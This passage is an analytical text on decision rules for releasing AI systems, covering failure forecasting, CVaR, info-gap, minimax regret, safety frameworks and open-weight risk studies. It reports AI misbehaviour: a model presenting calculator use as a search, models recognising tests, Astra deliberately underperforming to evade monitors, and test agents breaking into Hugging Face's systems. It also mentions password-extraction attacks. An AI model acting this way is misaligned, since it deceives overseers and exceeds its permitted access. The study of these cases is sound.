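The line through the ten highest scores gives a bad forecast if the tail bends or if the test lacks a rare kind of query that occurs in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such errors on real user prompts marked as toxic. They predicted the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

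A better forecasting method can't help if a model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model to make its rare failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of queries into a small mock test and a large mock deployment, used the test to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

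A model can also become easier to predict because it fails more often. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a query's risk score.

The main language experiment was a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that a program had optimised to extract the password, so a test of 44 prompts usually included none, while a deployment of 891 usually included at least one. Training for predictability cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the error itself shrank about eightfold. Training directly for lower risk cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6, although both kinds of training made leaks far rarer.

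The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a simulated grid with traps, the method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for higher reward cut it by a factor of 15. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method cut the error by a factor of 3.2. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of at most 8 billion parameters and warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of safety. A model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, past the part that the score covers. They checked 8,064 longer replies per model and found 388 leaks before training and none afterwards.

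### Replaying past conversations

These experiments mostly used machine-written queries or public collections. A developer with an existing service can use its own traffic instead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write a new one. An automated grader then counts the unwanted replies.

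Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared such forecasts with real use after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 series and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

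Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation, because many rates barely changed. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate for 8. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated tools and settings differed from the real ones. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The queries had therefore changed little between the two releases, at least in ways that affected these rates.

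Replaying real conversations also reduces the problem of models behaving differently when they detect a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests.

The method counts failures without extrapolating, so it can't measure very rare ones. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages, close to the rate at which C stops being worthwhile. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

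### Averaging the worst cases

With an estimated distribution, a chooser can give bad outcomes extra weight without considering only the very worst. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average payoff in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. If the organisation estimates a 60% chance of ordinary use, 30% of shifted use and 10% of attack, the payoffs in the original running table give these results:

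| Fraction averaged | K (present process) | B (cautious AI system) | C (powerful AI system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 30 | 59 | 77 |
| Worst 50% | 30 | 48 | 54 |
| Worst 20% | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| Worst 10% | 30 | 20 | −10 |

For example, the worst 20% of cases for C are the 10% with an attack and another 10% with shifted use, so the average is $(-10+60)/2=25$. The organisation should choose C if $\alpha$ is above 40%, B if it is between 15% and 40%, and K if it is below 15%.

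CVaR is itself a worst case, but over distributions instead of conditions. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the equivalent form, in which an imagined adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(a)=\min_{q}\sum_s q(s)\,w(a,s)\quad\text{with}\quad q(s)\le\frac{p(s)}{\alpha}\ \text{ and }\ \sum_s q(s)=1 .$$

With $\alpha$ at 20%, the adversary can raise the probability of attack from 10% to 50% and assign the remaining probability to shifted use. C's expected payoff is then 25, as before. With $\alpha$ at 100%, the adversary can't change the probabilities, and CVaR is the ordinary average. At 10% or below, the adversary can make an attack certain, and CVaR equals the maximin score. CVaR is therefore maxmin expected utility with a set of probabilities built around an estimate, as in distributionally robust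 optimisation. A condition with an estimated probability of zero stays at zero, as it does in sets built on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A related measure, *value at risk*, reports only the payoff at the edge of the worst fraction. For C it is 60 at the 20% level, and it would still be 60 if the payoff under attack fell from −10 to −1,000. CVaR would fall from 25 to −470. Engineers can also train a system to improve its CVaR. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) gives a formula for losses $L$, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, that suits this purpose:

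$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\,E\big[\max(L-t,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $t$ is the cutoff for the worst fraction, so a program can search for $t$ and better system settings at the same time.

Someone still has to choose $\alpha$ and decide what counts as a case. If each request is a case and $\alpha$ is 1%, a one-in-a-million failure counts as much as a one-in-10,000 failure would in the ordinary average. C's failures would then count as $50 per request instead of 50 cents. If each case is a year, the organisation expects about 3,650 failures, and in the worst 1% of years it would have only about 4% more, provided the failures are independent. They would not be independent if many attackers exploited the same flaw in the same week.

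### Attackers do not draw from past traffic

All of these methods need a distribution of queries, but under ambiguity no single distribution is warranted. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They say they did not study cases where the two differ, which may happen if attackers adapt their queries to the model or people put it to new uses. OpenAI warns that past traffic may not match the way people use a more capable model, and treats its simulation as an addition to red-teaming.

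The fraudster found the one message format in a million that C mishandles. If 1 in every 1,000 messages C receives comes from him in that format, C fails about 10,000 times a day instead of the ten times expected by chance. A forecast of ten would still have been accurate for the distribution it assumed.

Worst-case estimates can fail even when new traffic is close to the old. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. For example, adding a dangerous query to one message in a million barely changes either distance, but ten million messages will include about ten such queries.

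Jones and colleagues point out that red-teaming has the opposite weakness, because a search that optimises for failures can find ones too rare to come up in use. An organisation can use red-teaming to learn what a skilled attacker could do and the forecast to estimate how often ordinary customers will encounter failures.

A developer can also repeat the forecast under several distributions. OpenAI reran its simulation using about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, which let it estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. The public data therefore gave a usable second estimate, though it was also a sample of past conversations.

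Suppose the organisation forecasts that C will fail on one in a million ordinary messages, and its red team finds that 1 in 1,000 messages from a skilled attacker succeeds. If attackers send a share $x$ of all messages, C is worth using as long as

$$(1-x)\,10^{-6}+x\,10^{-3}<\frac{1}{250{,}000},$$

which holds if $x$ is below about 0.3%, or 30,000 messages a day. That limit depends heavily on the attackers' skill. If they improve until one message in ten succeeds, it falls to about 300 messages a day, which a single fraudster with a script could send.

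## From test results to release decisions

Someone still has to decide whether to release a system after seeing the red-team reports and failure forecasts. Most developers that publish a release policy use thresholds. They set a level that a system must reach or stay below, and state what they will do in each case.

### Good enough in every condition

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A pass-fail threshold works this way, and so did the decent minimum that Sunstein suggested. Setting that minimum at 0 in every condition ruled out C, and B then had a higher average than K.

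The floor alone isn't enough to select B, because a manager who takes the first option that passes will keep K if she looks at K first. A floor also makes the choice very sensitive to small changes near it. If C's supplier raised its payoff under attack from −10 to −1, C would still fail. At 0, C would pass and be chosen for having the highest average, 53.3.

Developers usually apply their thresholds to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. A model that crosses a capability threshold can therefore still be released, but only if its safeguards pass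 a second test.

The second test does not specify a number, which is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not already on their list, which is another instance of the missing column problem.

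These scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The low scores may partly reflect how young the field is, but inexperience can't fully explain them, because a company that adopted its peers' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

The wording of these policies matters more now that laws refer to them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires such a policy. California's SB-53 makes large developers publish one and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own policies may also encourage them to commit to less.

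### How far the floor holds

A floor in every condition is only as good as the list of conditions. *Info-gap decision theory*, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, replaces the list with a distance. The chooser starts from a best estimate $\hat u$ of the conditions, sets a floor $\tau$, and works out how far conditions can move from the estimate before each option falls below the floor:

$$\hat\alpha(a)=\max\{\alpha\ge 0:\ w(a,u)\ge\tau\ \text{ for every } u \text{ within distance } \alpha \text{ of } \hat u\}.$$

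The rule, which Ben-Haim calls robust satisficing, picks the option with the largest $\hat\alpha$. The version described earlier is more lenient because it lets the payoff fall below the target in proportion to the distance.

For the organisation with records of 60% ordinary use, 40% shifted use and no attacks, $u$ is the mix of conditions and $w(a,u)$ is the expected payoff of $a$ under that mix. The distance between two mixes is the share of requests that changes from one to the other.

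| Floor | K holds up to | B holds up to | C holds up to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | any change | 0.67 | 0.49 | K |
| 40 | fails at once | 0.44 | 0.40 | B |
| 50 | fails at once | 0.24 | 0.31 | C |

Raising the floor from 40 to 50 changes the choice from B to C, because B scores only 12 points above 50 even on familiar requests. With a target of 50, the more lenient version still picks B, because it counts how far C falls once conditions move beyond 0.31 and info-gap does not.

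Sniedovich, whose tutorial on maximin appeared earlier, has long argued that info-gap is maximin under another name. His argument is easy to reproduce. Let the chooser pick both an option $a$ and a distance $\alpha$, and score the pair by

$$\max_{a,\alpha}\ \min_{u \text{ within } \alpha \text{ of } \hat u}\ \varphi(a,\alpha,u),$$

where $\varphi$ is $\alpha$ if the option meets the floor in condition $u$ and 0 if it doesn't. One breach anywhere within the distance makes the worst score 0, so the best pair has the largest distance with no breach, exactly as in the info-gap formula.

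The mathematics is correct, but info-gap can still help managers who know what payoff they need and can't say how far next year's requests will drift from last year's. Sniedovich's other objection is more serious. Measuring outwards from an estimate makes sense only if the estimate is roughly right, and under severe uncertainty it may not be. If a fraud campaign moved half of all requests from ordinary use to attacks, the mix would be 0.5 away from the records. Info-gap with a floor of 50 chose C, but C's expected payoff would then be 29, compared with 37 for B.

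### Comparing a release with what already exists

Developers who use floors and distances judge a system on its own. They can also ask how much its release would add to the harm people can already do with other systems.

OpenAI faced this question with gpt-oss, the *open-weight* model it released in August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and change it. Testing the model as released therefore understates the danger, because an attacker can remove its refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make gpt-oss. They altered copies of the model to make them as capable as they could in biology and hacking, then tested the copies.

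They compared the results with those of three open-weight models from other companies (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High level.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's own tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Level or slightly ahead on three tests, clearly ahead on one |
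| Biology, tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking | No better on any test | Not compared |

In simulated computer networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an altered gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve three quarters of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker searching a private copy of software could make that many tries, but one who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

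The paper concluded that the release might add slightly to what people could do in biology without much advancing what the best models could do. It reports that these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison with existing open-weight models is closer to regret than to maximin. Suppose a release is worth 40 points if all its users are ordinary ones, and a skilled attacker does 60 points of harm with the new model or 58 with the best model already available.

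| | Ordinary users only | Skilled attacker | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 40 | −60 | 2 |
| Withhold | 0 | −58 | 40 |

Under maximin, the developer withholds the model because the worst outcome of withholding is −58, compared with −60 for releasing. Under minimax regret, the developer releases it, because releasing can score at most 2 points lower than withholding, while withholding could score 40 points lower than releasing. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate the benefits of release, so they did not apply minimax regret in full, but they considered the difference between −60 and −58, which fits that rule.

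The study compared an altered gpt-oss with unaltered rival models. This makes the rivals look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands, and so exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. The method could also understate the risk, because a real attacker might find better ways to alter gpt-oss, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

A more serious problem is that harm can accumulate over a series of releases. If each new model adds 2 points of harm to what was available before, 20 releases add 40 points, even though each one passes the comparison. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk too.

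Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) try to combine the two approaches in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Developers would judge a model by the most a well-resourced outsider could get out of it, then compare the model with tools people already have. The thresholds would be lower than for closed models, because a developer can't monitor or recall a model that people have downloaded.

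The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk stays broadly acceptable even after malicious changes, and the developer releases the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users. In the red zone, it suspends the release. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, which vetted security partners tested before the developer widened access and finally released the weights. A developer that follows this order can still stop at any stage before releasing the weights.

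They also claim that altering a model in tests gives a tighter upper bound on its worst behaviour. That can be true for people who only send the model messages, since altering a model usually gets more out of it than prompting does, but not for people who alter it more skilfully than the testers did. The zones also have no numerical boundaries. A model crosses a threshold when its risks outpace society's ability to absorb them. Tse and colleagues leave that to an overall judgment, so two developers could apply the framework honestly and put the same model in different zones.

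### Acting on what tests cannot rule out

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, in July 2025, it treated the system as High in biology. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the document published with the system, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system met this definition, and it called the decision precautionary. The safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious ones for experts to review (Fortune, 2025).

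The evidence was mixed. SecureBio picked ten very hard biology questions that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Other experts found that ChatGPT agent still made mistakes that could set a user with some experience back by months. OpenAI also argued that recent models had each improved a little, and that improvements too small to matter individually could together push a model over the threshold. Considering them together helps prevent a series of releases from crossing the threshold unnoticed.

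OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because other prompts, tools or training might bring out more. A test that gives only a lower bound can't rule out a higher capability, so a developer that acted on every possibility it couldn't rule out would treat all its models as Critical. In practice, "cannot rule out" must mean that the possibility is too likely to ignore, and judging that requires a rough probability, even if nobody writes it down.

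Even a low probability can justify safeguards if they impose little burden and the possible loss is very large, as in the example that supported Harsanyi. But outsiders can't tell how likely a capability has to be before a company acts, and they may have trouble checking what it does next. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a post about the launch, a critic called OpenAI's standard for High security so vague that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it.

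Anthropic described the same difficulty in February 2026. It judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so part of its response no longer depended on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

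The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. It had assessed earlier models as High, so this wording distinguished Astra from them. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also promised to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

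On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, it had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. The unfavourable assumption was right here, and acting on it gained more than three weeks of protection. But one success doesn't show how often such caution is needless. To estimate that, someone would have to count the models that a company treated as dangerous and later found were not.

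OpenAI released Astra two days later. It had applied worst-case reasoning only to what the model could do, and judged the safeguards by estimating how well they worked. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for the previous model. If the 91.5% rate applied independently to each try, Astra would have only about a 41% chance of refusing ten in a row. OpenAI also uses classifiers to screen for misuse, monitors what the model does, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

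OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a measure closer to maximin, which gives an attacker several attempts and counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them. The card also reports that Astra, when told to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught. If a model did this unprompted, its test scores would still be a lower bound on its abilities, but perhaps a very low one.

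### When competitors do not pause

A threshold is most demanding when a developer can't meet the safeguard requirement and has promised to stop. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing development and deployment in that case. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

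Anthropic's reason depends on how other developers behave, which it can't control. It argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that if one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The structure is easier to see with invented payoffs that measure how well things go for the world.

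| One developer's choice | Competitors pause | Competitors continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 80 | 10 |
| Continue with the safeguards it has | 60 | 20 |

Maximin favours continuing, because its worst score is 20 and the worst score for pausing is 10. Minimax regret favours pausing, which falls at most 10 points short of the better choice, while continuing can fall 20 short. If every developer has this table and follows maximin, they all continue, and each creates the condition the others feared. They end up with 20 points when they could have had 80.

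A promise to pause if the others do would avoid this, provided each company can check on the rest. Anthropic has made some commitments of this kind and can still pause alone. Critics of the change can dispute the values in the second column. Continuing may be worth less than 20 if it speeds up competitors, and pausing may be worth more than 10 if a leading company's pause would persuade a government to act. Stelling and colleagues had raised a related concern in 2025, that if companies measure risk relative to competitors, standards could weaken across the industry without any one company appearing reckless.

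### Tests that cause harm

Testing is usually the cautious option, but a demanding test has its own worst case. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. The agents had not been released to the public. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident and the early evidence about Astra as OpenAI's reasons for strengthening monitoring and containment at every stage of training. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

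The running example shows how to weigh such a test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that C has a flaw that would make its payoff −1,000, and otherwise its payoff is 100. Without a test the organisation would release C, since the expected payoff is 45 and K's is 30. A test on fake accounts finds the flaw 60% of the time, and a test on live accounts finds it 90% of the time. Finding the flaw saves 1,030 points, because the organisation keeps K instead. Ignoring false alarms, the two tests are worth

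$$0.05\times0.6\times1{,}030\approx 31 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05\times0.9\times1{,}030\approx 46 .$$

The live test is worth about 15 points more, so if it could itself cause 1,000 points of damage, it is the better test only when the chance of that damage is below about 1.5%. A maximin chooser would reject the live test however small that chance, and would lose the information it could provide.

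Isolating a test makes it safer but may make it less realistic. After the incident, OpenAI built a simulated version of the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy targets. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI could therefore test for a dangerous tendency without exposing another company's systems. The results are weaker evidence about behaviour outside the simulation, and OpenAI later added a note to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

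### Free experimentation up to a hard limit

Developers learn about a technology by building it, and they may not tell regulators what they learn. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best guaranteed result for a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn or how quickly. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer chooses how far to take it, can't undo what it has done, and always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would.

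The best guarantee comes from a simple rule under which the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, can experiment up to a set level at no further charge, and may not go beyond that level. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this to a *regulatory sandbox*, in which companies can try out new products under supervision. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

An example shows why it works. Suppose a technology developed to level $l$ gives both sides a benefit of $10l$ if it is beneficial. If it is harmful, the developer loses $l^2$ and the public loses $4l^2$. Both start with even odds, so the expected payoffs are

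$$U(l)=5l-\tfrac12 l^2 \quad\text{(developer)}, \qquad V(l)=5l-2l^2 \quad\text{(public)}.$$

With no limit or fee, a developer that learns nothing goes to level 5, where the public's expected payoff is −25. The rule sets the limit at level 2, where the sum of the developer's expected gain and the public's expected payoff is highest. It sets the fee at 8, the developer's whole expected gain at that level. The public's guarantee is then $V(2)+8=10$.

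If the developer gets bad news and stops before the limit, the public would also want it to stop, because the developer is always more eager than the public to continue. But a charge on each extra step could make the developer stop when the public would want it to continue.

The limit stops the developer from going too far on moderately good news. If the developer comes to think the technology is 60% likely to be beneficial, it wants to go to level 7.5, but the public would want only about 1.9. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a limit, the regulator's result can become arbitrarily bad. In the worst learning process, the developer grows steadily more confident because no disaster has happened yet, and so keeps going when the technology is harmful.

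The limit can be too strict. If the evidence raised the probability of benefit to 90%, the public would want level 11, but the rule would still stop at 2. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that when the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit as its own beliefs change, without relying on the developer's reported findings. The model also requires a starting probability that the technology is beneficial, so it covers ignorance about learning but not full ambiguity.

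The organisation could treat C's supplier in a similar way. It could let C handle up to 1,000 requests a day, with small refunds only, and let the supplier adjust the system freely within those limits. A year without a serious failure would make the supplier more confident, but the organisation would raise the limits only after having its own testers try to break C and checking the results itself.
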